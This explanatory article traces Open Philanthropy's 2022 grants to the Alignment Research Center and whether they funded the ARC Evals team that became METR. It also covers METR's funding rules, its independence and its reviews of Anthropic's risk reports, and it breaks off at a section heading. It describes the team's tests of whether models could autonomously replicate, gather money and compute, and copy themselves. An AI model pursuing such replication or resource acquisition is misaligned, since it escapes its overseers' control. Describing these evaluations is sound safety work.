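# Open Philanthropy's early funding of ARC Evals, the team that became METR

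## The Alignment Research Center, its evaluations team and Open Philanthropy

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research and pronounced "meter", is a nonprofit that studies what the most advanced AI systems can do and the dangers that result. It began in 2022 as a small team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team took the name ARC Evals and left ARC at the end of 2023. During 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended two grants to ARC totalling about $1.5 million. Both were for general support, so ARC could spend the money on any of its work, and neither named the evaluations team. Whether Open Philanthropy paid for METR's beginnings therefore depends on how ARC was organised and how much one can infer from a grant record.

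### From theory to testing

ARC started as a very small theory group. Its founder, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, introduced it in April 2021 as a nonprofit for "intent alignment research", the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want of them (Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*). When ARC advertised for researchers early in 2022, its only research staff were Christiano and Mark Xu, and it hoped to add one or two more at salaries between $150,000 and $400,000 a year. Much of the work was conceptual. A researcher proposed an algorithm for training a safe system, then looked for a case in which it would fail. ARC wanted methods that would keep working however large AI models became.

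An evaluation, by contrast, is an experiment on an existing model to find out whether it can do a particular dangerous thing. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and took up this work at ARC. In *34*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes told Filan (2024) that it began as conversations with Christiano about what a good AI company ought to do. By late 2022 the two of them and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk were asking what companies should promise in public. A promise to stop at a certain level of danger is of little use unless someone can tell when a model has reached that level, which requires tests. While still at ARC, Barnes also gave a simpler reason for the project in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, saying that someone ought to check dangerous systems before companies build them, and certainly before they connect them to the internet.

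The project started cheaply. In July 2022, Barnes had three or four contractors and interns and was looking for three to ten more contractors, at $50 an hour for at least 20 hours a week (Barnes 2022, *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*). Ten new contractors working the minimum hours would have cost ARC $10,000 a week. Barnes ran the project with advice from Christiano, ARC's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. On its home page, ARC Evals described itself as "largely siloed from ARC's other work".

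### The test for autonomous replication

The team's main test in these years was for autonomous replication, meaning an AI's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Barnes told Filan that the team chose this test to get the earliest warning, because a model that can gather resources and coordinate its copies could do serious damage before it was clever enough to do the same damage under tight restrictions. The test also covers several dangers at once, since a model with money and many copies could work on weapons or cyberattacks at a scale that no tester could match.

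In the first version, in 2022, contractors used a web interface to simulate the outside world, much like the narrator of a text-based game, while a language model tried to earn money and copy itself. They also suggested good next moves and rated the model's own. In another part of the work, the group looked for a step that was essential to any such plan and that current models seemed unable to manage under any prompt. Someone then tried to disprove this by showing that the model could avoid the step or manage it with a better prompt, extra training or a helper program.

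By 2023 the models had real tools. Staff ran a model in a loop and told it in a prompt that it could run code on a remote server, read the results, control a browser and reason in writing. They also gave it a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on the server. The model replied with an action. If the action was safe and legal, staff carried it out and sent back the output, and the model chose its next action. If the action could do harm in the real world or would take too long, they simulated the result. For example, they redirected the model's emails to a researcher, who answered according to that experiment's instructions. They also noted where the model got stuck and made small changes to the prompt, because a capable model can fail when its prompt is badly written.

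ARC Evals concluded that even the most capable public models could not complete fairly basic steps toward autonomous replication. It did not consider the tests robust, partly because it had not yet fine-tuned the models (trained them further to fix some of their weaknesses). ARC Evals called the work a pilot study in its first public report on the method, released in August 2023.

The result concerns the models of 2023 and is no guide to the systems of late 2026. The old ARC Evals home page, for example, listed discovering new cybersecurity exploits among the things that AI would probably do at some point. METR has since removed that item from the list and noted in a footnote on its current website that AI systems can now do it.

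### GPT-4, Claude and the word "audit"

OpenAI approached the team before releasing GPT-4, as part of a wider programme of red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave. Anthropic gave the team early access to Claude. In GPT-4's system card, which describes the model's risks, OpenAI reported ARC's preliminary finding that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own. The team published its own account, METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), on 17 March. Barnes wrote at the time that ARC was partnering with the two companies "as a third-party evaluator".

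That phrase led some readers to believe that ARC Evals inspected AI companies on the public's behalf, as did the team's home page, which mentioned partnerships and said the team might one day certify companies. In 2024 METR said that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The work had consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations. It was all covered by confidentiality agreements, so the team was neither entitled nor obliged to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a decision to release a model.

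The team also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI had let it test several early versions of GPT-4 but not fine-tune them, and had not given it the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. OpenAI disclosed these limits in the system card and noted that ARC would have to run further experiments before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. The 2024 clarification therefore took back less than it might seem to, because the cautions had been there from the start, alongside some looser language about partnership.

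Later events gave the GPT-4 finding a little support. Before the release, the team had forecast how often the public would elicit abilities from GPT-4 that the team's own testers had missed. Barnes told Filan that these surprises were at the low end of the forecast. Barnes still did not rule out that the right technique might get far more out of the model, since the team had no systematic way to establish an upper limit.

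METR has since moved closer to the role it disclaimed. Its publications list, *Updates*, has summaries of what it calls independent evaluations before release, including those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).

### The separation from ARC

ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC in the coming months and become a standalone organisation. On 4 December it announced its new name, METR. It explained that its "incubation period" at ARC was coming to an end. Barnes similarly told Filan that the evaluations work had gradually turned into "a real organization". The practical break was probably less sharp than the two announcements made it appear, since METR's review of the year counted 2023 as its first full year of operation, although it had spent nearly all of it inside ARC.

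ARC continued without the team, and its founder, Christiano, later stopped leading it. ARC now has Jacob Hilton as president and five full-time researchers. Christiano went on to work on AI standards for the US government, and the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, later appointed him to its board.

Before December 2023, the evaluations team was a project of ARC, so a donor who wanted to support it would ordinarily have given to ARC. The donor could earmark the grant by naming the team in its stated purpose, or give general support and let ARC's management decide how to divide the money.

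### How Open Philanthropy makes and records grants

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for highly effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, saying it wanted to help more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz. Its former programme areas became funds to which other donors can contribute, though it expected its work with Good Ventures to keep growing (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Both ARC grants were made before the name change.

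A typical entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database begins with the words "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant". Its staff looked for organisations to support, investigated them and proposed a sum, and another entity then awarded the money. Most often this was the Good Ventures Foundation, as Open Philanthropy's *Governance* set out, but it could also be an affiliated organisation or a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts. The system continued after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, whose *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains to grantees why their money comes from a body with a different name.

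Open Philanthropy was closely tied to the funders it advised. Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. Tuna chaired both of Open Philanthropy's governing boards, and Moskovitz sat on both. Saying that Open Philanthropy funded ARC is therefore fair shorthand. The difference between adviser and payer matters mainly when searching financial records, which may list the payer as Good Ventures or as the charity that holds a donor-advised fund.

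Open Philanthropy's database listed two grants to ARC, one of $265,000 and one of $1,250,000. Each entry had only a title, the grantee's name, a focus area ("Potential Risks from Advanced AI"), an amount, a date and a description of a few sentences. Good Ventures also keeps a database, and grants that it funds on Open Philanthropy's advice generally appear in both. It lists the larger ARC grant in *Alignment Research Center*, which suggests that the foundation funded it.

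The date Good Ventures publishes for a grant is when it officially committed the money, and it pays some grants out over several years, as its *How do we decide what to fund?* explains. The November 2022 grant to ARC covered two years and ran well past the evaluations team's departure. The grant's entry in these records has no payment schedule.

It also omits how ARC planned to divide the money and why Open Philanthropy chose the amount. Barnes's team had been at work for some months by November 2022, yet the description covers only research on aligning AI with human interests, using techniques that could work on current systems and scale up to future ones. Open Philanthropy described ARC in much the same terms in the entry for the earlier grant. Neither description mentions that ARC tested AI models.

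The database does not include every grant. Coefficient Giving publishes "many" of its grants and makes exceptions where publicity could put people at risk, for instance in a sensitive political setting. The database can also omit grants made through a pooled fund. Open Philanthropy recorded Good Ventures' $20 million gift to the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which several donors support and Open Philanthropy managed, but the fund's own grants were listed on the fund's website instead. Neither exception fits a California AI nonprofit especially well, so a further, unlisted grant to ARC seems unlikely, though the database alone cannot rule one out.

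## The grants of 2022 and 2023

Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to ARC in March 2022, before ARC had an evaluations team and while Barnes was still at OpenAI. The grant was $265,000 for general support, with no stated term. This was a large sum for ARC, which had spent only $153,352 in 2021, its first year, according to Grantable, a website that summarises nonprofits' tax returns. ARC may have spent some of the grant on evaluations later in 2022, but Open Philanthropy probably did not have that work in mind.

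The second grant is harder to interpret. When Open Philanthropy recommended the two-year grant of $1,250,000 in November 2022, Barnes's project was already under way, and Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew about it. Its co-founder Karnofsky was advising Barnes. He also sat on ARC's board as unpaid secretary and treasurer, working about an hour a week, according to Intellispect's summary of ARC's 2022 Form 990, the annual financial return filed by US nonprofits. The database entry for the grant does not mention Karnofsky's role at ARC.

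The Good Ventures Foundation paid both grants. According to Granted AI's summary of the foundation's tax returns, it listed the purpose of the $265,000 grant as "general support" and that of the larger grant as "research related to AI alignment". The second description is slightly narrower than the wording in Open Philanthropy's database, though "related to", read loosely, would cover testing models.

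The two grants total $1,515,000. Open Philanthropy's database does not show how the money was split between ARC's theory and evaluations work, and ARC does not appear to have published the split either. ARC's tax returns describe the two as separate programmes, but the published summaries include no spending figure for either.

The evaluations team probably cost well under $800,000 in 2022, its first year. ARC spent $1,425,170 that year. About $262,000 of this went out as grants, nearly all to individuals, and most of it was probably prize money from a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the theoretical problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows. Mark Xu, who worked on theory, earned $365,792. The remaining sum of just under $800,000 covered the six people ARC hired for evaluations and all other expenses, including summer interns, travel, lawyers and a week-long retreat for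 the contest's winners.

ARC was not short of money at the end of that year either, with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $3.36 million, more than twice its annual spending. Donors had restricted the use of only $17,457 of this, so management could have put nearly all the rest into either programme.

### The FTX grant

ARC had also received $1.25 million in 2022 from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed that November, owing its customers billions of dollars. ARC's *Funding from FTX* said that the grant "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors" and that ARC intended to return the full amount. ARC would set the money aside until it could see how to return it responsibly, but said it might change its mind if, for example, the customers unexpectedly got all their money back.

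ARC called returning its FTX grant a "particularly straightforward decision", because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. In 2024 it added a note saying it had returned the grant to the FTX bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

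Open Philanthropy committed its second grant in the month of the collapse, and the amount, $1.25 million, was exactly that of the lost grant. Neither organisation has said that the second grant was a replacement. The sum is a fairly ordinary round figure for a grant, and Open Philanthropy described its second grant as a continuation of the support it had given in March. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, could also have filled the gap. He gave ARC $2,179,000 for general support through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises rounds of grant recommendations for Tallinn and a few other funders. OpenBook, a database of donations, dates that gift to December 2022.

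Tallinn's gift was larger than Open Philanthropy's two grants combined, and it did not name the evaluations team either. (OpenBook's page on ARC leaves out Open Philanthropy's November grant, so a reader who relied on it would put Open Philanthropy's support at $265,000.)

### Grants that named the team

Some donors earmarked money for particular work at ARC. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, gave $72,000 for the theory side's retreat for contest winners (Bergal 2023, *April 2023*). The earliest public grants earmarked for evaluations came in 2023, after the team had tested GPT-4 and Claude.

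The main figure, $3,247,000, comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which lists it for "Alignment Research Center (Evals Team)" with the purpose "General Support of Evals Team". It was the largest grant in the round. The team could use the money as it saw fit, but ARC was not supposed to spend it on theory.

SFF set its grant amounts using what it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Six recommenders read the applications, and each estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation. An algorithm then took the recommenders in turn, allotting money according to each one's estimates. The recommenders discussed the result, revised their estimates and ran the simulation again. The funders decided how much to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. SFF says this procedure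 tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like moderately well. The size of the grant is therefore good evidence that someone in the round thought highly of the evaluations team, but weaker evidence of a consensus.

In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, also published a grant of $1,401,000 for the team. FLI explained the purpose much more fully than Open Philanthropy had for either of its grants. It said the team would build tests of what advanced models can do, find out how far away dangerous AI is and "create metrics that labs can make commitments around".

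The two figures overlap, so adding them to get $4,648,000 would count FLI's money twice. The SFF round had two funders, Tallinn and FLI, and the amounts in its announcement combine what both gave. SFF's full list of past grants misleadingly names Tallinn alone as the source of the $3,247,000. For the next round, in the second half of 2023, the list separates the two funders. For example, it shows $162,000 from FLI and $179,000 from Tallinn for AI Impacts.

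Vipul Naik pointed out in a November 2023 comment on Austin (2023), *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, that the split between the two funders was missing, and suggested working it out from their own lists. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* supports that approach, since several other recipients it lists, including Redwood Research and Ought, were also in the SFF round.

Cause IQ, another site that compiles nonprofits' tax returns, shows a $1,846,000 grant to ARC from the charity Founders Pledge for "General Support of Arc Evals Team". Together with FLI's $1,401,000, that exactly matches the announced total of $3,247,000. The Founders Pledge payment was presumably Tallinn's share, sent through an intermediary. SFF had warned that some of its recommended grants might fall through, but the match suggests that this one was paid in full.

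### How the sums compare

| Donor | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Names the evaluations team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $265,000 | General support | No |
| FTX Foundation | 2022 | $1,250,000 (later returned) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2022 | $72,000 | Retreat for contest winners | No |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years | General support | No |
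| Jaan Tallinn | December 2022 | $2,179,000 | General support | No |
| Jaan Tallinn, apparently through Founders Pledge | 2023 | $1,846,000 | General support of the team | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $1,401,000 | Support for the team | Yes |

Open Philanthropy's $1,515,000 is a little under half of the $3,247,000 that Tallinn and FLI earmarked for the team. Even if ARC had spent all $1,515,000 on evaluations, Open Philanthropy would have been the smaller source. Tallinn alone gave ARC about $4 million over the two years, if the Founders Pledge payment was his.

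Several million dollars of ARC's income in 2022 and 2023 came from donors or grants that do not appear in the table. ARC reported revenue of $4,466,022 in 2022 and $10,043,597 in 2023, a total of about $14.5 million. Open Philanthropy's two grants amount to roughly 10% of that total, and the earmarked grants to 22%. Cause IQ also lists $1.5 million from the Effective Ventures Foundation USA for "general nonprofit support", but gives no year.

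The shares for single years are much less reliable, mainly because of the two-year grant. If ARC counted all of it as income in 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied about a third of that year's revenue and none of the next year's. If ARC counted it in 2023, the shares are 6% for 2022 and 12% for 2023. The second version looks more likely, because Granted AI lists the payment under 2023 and ARC's balance sheet for the end of 2022 shows no grants still owed to it. If ARC had already counted the promised money as income, the balance sheet should have listed it as owed. The Good Ventures Foundation could still have paid the whole sum in the last weeks of 2022.

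The grant's term also extended beyond the team's time at ARC. If the $1,250,000 were spread evenly over 24 months, about $680,000 would fall in the period when the team was part of ARC. On that basis, Open Philanthropy's combined support for ARC's theory and evaluations work in that period comes to about $945,000.

The FTX grant, which ARC received but did not keep, does not seem to distort the totals for 2022, because ARC's reported revenue of about $4.5 million appears to exclude it. The balance sheet lists "other liabilities" of exactly $1,250,000, almost certainly the sum that ARC had set aside. ARC began the year with net assets of about $322,000 and reported a surplus of $3,040,852, which together equal its reported net assets at the end of the year. If revenue had included the grant, setting it aside as a debt would have required a matching charge of $1.25 million somewhere in the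 accounts, and there is no such charge.

The accounts for 2023 are less clear. The same arithmetic implies that ARC owed only about $277,000 at the end of that year, so its books no longer showed the $1.25 million as a debt. ARC may have repaid the money during 2023 and mentioned this publicly only in 2024. Or it may have counted the money as income in 2023 and recorded the repayment as a later expense. In that case, its true income over the two years was nearer $13.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's share rises from 10% to 11%.

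ARC's spending grew even faster than its income, from $1.4 million in 2022 to $6.3 million in 2023, while the number of employees rose from 8 to 28. Most of this growth was probably in evaluations, because ARC reported only two new staff and five visiting researchers for its theory work. The earmarked $3,247,000 would have covered about half of ARC's spending in 2023.

### What ARC passed on to METR

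ARC gave the team startup funding when it left. Kindora, which summarises the giving of US nonprofits, lists a single ARC grant of $4,553,935 to Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc, with the purpose "program spin-off". Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but that appears to be a labelling error. Grantable shows one grant of about this size in ARC's return for 2024, and Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* lists ARC among METR's donors for the same year.

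The transfer equalled nearly two-thirds of ARC's net assets at the end of 2023. It also made up about a third of METR's 2024 revenue, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR appears to have started 2024 with no net assets, since its net assets at the end of the year equalled its surplus for the year.

ARC also kept paying some of the staff for a while. METR's return for 2024 shows that Barnes, Wijk and two colleagues each received about 30% of their pay that year from a "related" organisation. This was evidently ARC, because the return shows that METR's treasurer, Kyle Scott, received $94,127 from the related organisation, and ARC reported paying Scott the same amount. Thirty per cent of a year's pay is a little under four months' salary, so the team probably moved to METR's payroll in the spring of 2024.

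The size of the transfer is the best evidence that the team received more than the publicly earmarked grants. Even if ARC had spent none of the $3,247,000 by the time of the separation, the transfer would have exceeded that sum by $1.3 million, and ARC had in fact been paying for the team's work throughout 2023. The difference must have come from general support or from gifts for the team that do not appear in the public lists.

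Those unlisted gifts could be substantial. ARC took in $5.2 million in 2024, a large sum for a small theory group, and some donors may have given money through ARC that they meant for METR. Some general support probably reached the evaluations team, but this does not establish that any of it came from Open Philanthropy, because general support is pooled and the accounts do not show how each donor's money was spent.

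Because ARC pooled its general funds, a grant could also help the team indirectly. If ARC used Open Philanthropy's money to pay its theorists, it could spend more of Tallinn's general support on evaluations. The earmarked grants of 2023 could have had the opposite effect. If they paid for evaluations that ARC would otherwise have covered from general funds, ARC could spend more of Open Philanthropy's money on theory.

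## METR's refusal of money from AI companies

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR says it "has not accepted funding from AI companies" to date, and it has a firmer rule for individuals, under which it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover gifts that an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic might otherwise make through a family foundation or a donor-advised fund.

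METR does accept free use of the companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for use of their models. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the companies cover some costs that donors would otherwise pay. Its funding statement gives no dollar value for this help. When METR clarified its auditing role in 2024, it acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had already provided computing credits.

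### The change on employees

METR used to be more willing to take donations from AI company employees. In *FYI*, a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes wrote that METR had not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations but was open to donations from people who worked there. It would refuse donations from senior decision-makers and keep employee donations below half of its funding. Barnes cited this openness and free model access as examples of METR's "conflicting incentives". The post appears to date from 2025, because a commenter refers to METR's October 2024 award from The Audacious Project as last year's.

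A limit of half of METR's revenue allows large donations from AI company employees. Its revenue in 2024 was roughly $14 million, so they could have given it nearly $7 million that year.

By late 2026 METR had stopped accepting donations from employees of AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* repeats the ban and says METR keeps its evaluations trustworthy by relying on "a wide range of independent donors", but gives no reason specific to employees. The most likely reason is that many of them own shares in their companies and would lose money if METR's findings delayed a product. The ban probably makes it harder for METR to hire. Barnes had written in the fundraising post that METR competes with AI companies for staff, that their pay was rising very fast, and that a shortage of money limited METR's hiring to some degree.

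| Form of support | Barnes's post (2025) | METR's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company payment for evaluations | None accepted | None accepted |
| Company donations | Not mentioned | None accepted |
| Donations from company employees | Open to them, with limits | Barred at frontier AI companies |
| Free model access and tokens | Accepted | Accepted |

METR's conflict of interest policy covers more than donations. In its summary of the policy, METR says it will reduce conflicts where it can and disclose any that remain in its report on the company concerned. Outsiders have to take part of this on trust, because METR sorts information about its funding and relations with AI companies, among other subjects, into six levels of confidentiality, and only the lowest is fully public (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

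### Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky

None of these rules would have stopped Open Philanthropy from funding the evaluations team, because Open Philanthropy did not develop AI. Even today's ban on gifts directed by employees would have allowed its two grants to ARC, because Karnofsky, the main personal link between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, did not yet work there.

Karnofsky, however, was connected to nearly everyone else involved. He was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive when it recommended its second grant in November 2022. He was also ARC's secretary and treasurer and an adviser to Barnes, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic. In March 2023, the team published an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

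Karnofsky thus helped to run both the organisation that recommended the grant and the charity that received it. His post at ARC was unpaid, so he had little to gain personally from the money, but it still matters whether he stepped back from the decision, and Open Philanthropy does not state this in its short entry for the grant. A separate worry is that he was advising people who tested Anthropic's model while his household stood to profit from the company.

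His formal role at ARC shrank in 2023. Citing ARC's return for that year, Cause IQ lists him as secretary and past treasurer, and Kyle Scott as treasurer. After the separation, he stayed on as an unpaid adviser to METR.

METR disclosed the conflict in a short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, which notes that he is married to Anthropic's president and "has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via his spouse". The biography lists him as director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, so METR must have written it after taking its new name in December 2023 and before he left for Anthropic. It does not mention his position at ARC, Open Philanthropy's grants, or whether he stayed out of METR's work on the two companies.

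Karnofsky joined Anthropic around the start of 2025 and argued for the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the revision abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky considered the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake. ARC Evals, which he had formerly advised, had publicly called policies of this kind promising in September 2023, and Anthropic's was one of the best known.

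There is no known grant to METR from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor. METR thanks more than a dozen donors by name, and neither Coefficient Giving nor Open Philanthropy is among them. The list is incomplete, since METR also thanks "many others" and receives money from pooled funds whose contributors it does not name. But it would be strange for METR to leave out a large direct grant.

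### The dispute over METR's independence

The fullest case against METR's independence is *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. It argues that METR, Apollo Research (another nongovernmental evaluator) and the UK's AI Security Institute are all subordinate to the companies they test, which decide whether and when an evaluator gets access and what it must keep secret. The adviser also reports hearing from insiders that they cannot publicly oppose AI companies without losing access, but does not identify the insiders or say where they work.

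The rest of the argument concerns people like Barnes, who used to work for AI companies. If evaluators and company staff share friends and career prospects, the adviser argues, an evaluator who criticises a company may put a friendship or a future job at risk. Evaluators may also think like company staff and so overlook the same dangers. On this view, Open Philanthropy is part of the problem, though it is not an AI company, because it has funded both OpenAI and evaluators. Karnofsky's marriage and later job at Anthropic are ties of this kind, and in the discussion that followed, the adviser called his move "entirely predictable".

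One commenter objected that this was guilt by association. The commenter argued that financial regulators also recruit from the firms they oversee, because few other people understand the business, and that critics would do better to look at what evaluators have done. The adviser replied that outsiders seldom see what evaluators do, because organisations choose what to publish. Personal ties are therefore useful evidence, the adviser said, even if they are weaker than a direct record of misconduct. A third participant thought it would help if at least some evaluators came from entirely outside the companies' social circle.

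Both sides have a point, but the argument about access is much stronger than the one about friendships. A company could withdraw access from an evaluator whose staff had never met anyone who worked there. Personal ties can show where bias might enter, and in Karnofsky's case the possible route is unusually short. No public evidence shows that he influenced a finding. (The adviser also has an interest in the outcome, since the essay ends by inviting people who fund evaluations to consider ControlAI instead.)

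Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, which is somewhat reassuring because the money did not depend on a particular test result. Open Philanthropy could not have demanded it back if ARC had found something alarming in Claude. It could have declined to renew the grants, but ARC had other donors and money in reserve.

Having several donors protects an evaluator's independence less if the donors share an interest. Tallinn, who gave ARC more than Open Philanthropy did, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. METR's published rule on donations covers AI companies and their employees but does not mention investors. Under a strict reading of independence, some of the team's other early money would therefore be open to question, as well as Open Philanthropy's.

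Disclosure helps less. Readers who know about Karnofsky's marriage can be more sceptical of a favourable finding about Anthropic, but they cannot tell how much to discount it.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic are a better test of its independence, because they show what it does when it disagrees with a company that gives it access. Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its own models. Its February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

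Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and told Anthropic that its summary was inaccurate. It also pointed out that asking only the employees with worrying answers to explain themselves could bias the results towards low risk, although it had no reason to think this had happened. METR based its own agreement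 largely on other evidence, including its tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating research.

The agreement for that review gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication and a right to remove sensitive information, but Anthropic used neither. It saw a list of METR's objections in March and a draft in April. METR dropped two of the objections from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. According to Akinai (2026, in Japanese), Anthropic no longer had a veto over METR's risk analysis by October 2026.

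The dispute over the August 2026 risk report touched on a more sensitive subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

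The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at about that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November alongside its own study, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

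In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member who had not worked on the study, went further and wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

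METR had therefore publicly contradicted Anthropic on a commercially important question while depending on the company for access. This is evidence against the claim that evaluators cannot speak against AI companies, but it is weaker evidence about the years when Open Philanthropy was funding ARC. By 2026 METR had more public standing than the small team had in 2022 and 2023, and Karnofsky had long since left ARC's board.

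METR was also limited in what it could show. It reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

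### What paying the evaluator would change

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's donors in effect paid for a detailed examination of one of the world's richest AI companies. The study took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its people.

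Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It believes evaluators should be properly compensated and wants the field to develop as larger industries have. It refuses any work in which its pay depends on the result. It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, which prevents a company from using them to reward a favourable report.

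Apollo's rules stop a client from buying a particular verdict and spare donors the cost of testing a company's products, but a disappointed client can still hire someone else next time. METR avoids that pressure because companies pay it no fees. However, it must keep persuading donors to support it, and it gives the companies a valuable service for free. The ControlAI adviser objects to this use of charitable and public money.

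Apollo also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. If ARC had applied the same rule in 2022, Karnofsky could have kept advising the team in general but would have had to stay out of its work on Claude. This rule is a stronger safeguard than disclosure for a conflict like his, and evaluators could adopt it whether or not they charged fees.

Neither approach gives an evaluator independent access to an unreleased model. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its expectations of evaluators included holding no shares in the company they assess and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of payment largely meets the financial condition. The operational condition is much harder to meet because Anthropic controls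 the internal data the team needs and, Akinai reports, provided its six members with computers and a place to work. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight.

An evaluator with this kind of access can find problems that no outsider could, but it also has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Legal requirements could strengthen the evaluator's position somewhat. One reply to the ControlAI adviser pointed out that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks. A company under such an obligation could not easily do without evaluators, though it might still prefer a lenient one.

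## Who has funded METR since it became independent

METR announced its first large award as an independent nonprofit in October 2024, ten months after taking its new name. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the policy research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. METR now calls this its "first institutional-scale funding", although donors had earmarked more than $3 million for the team while it was still part of ARC.

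### The Audacious Project and Canary

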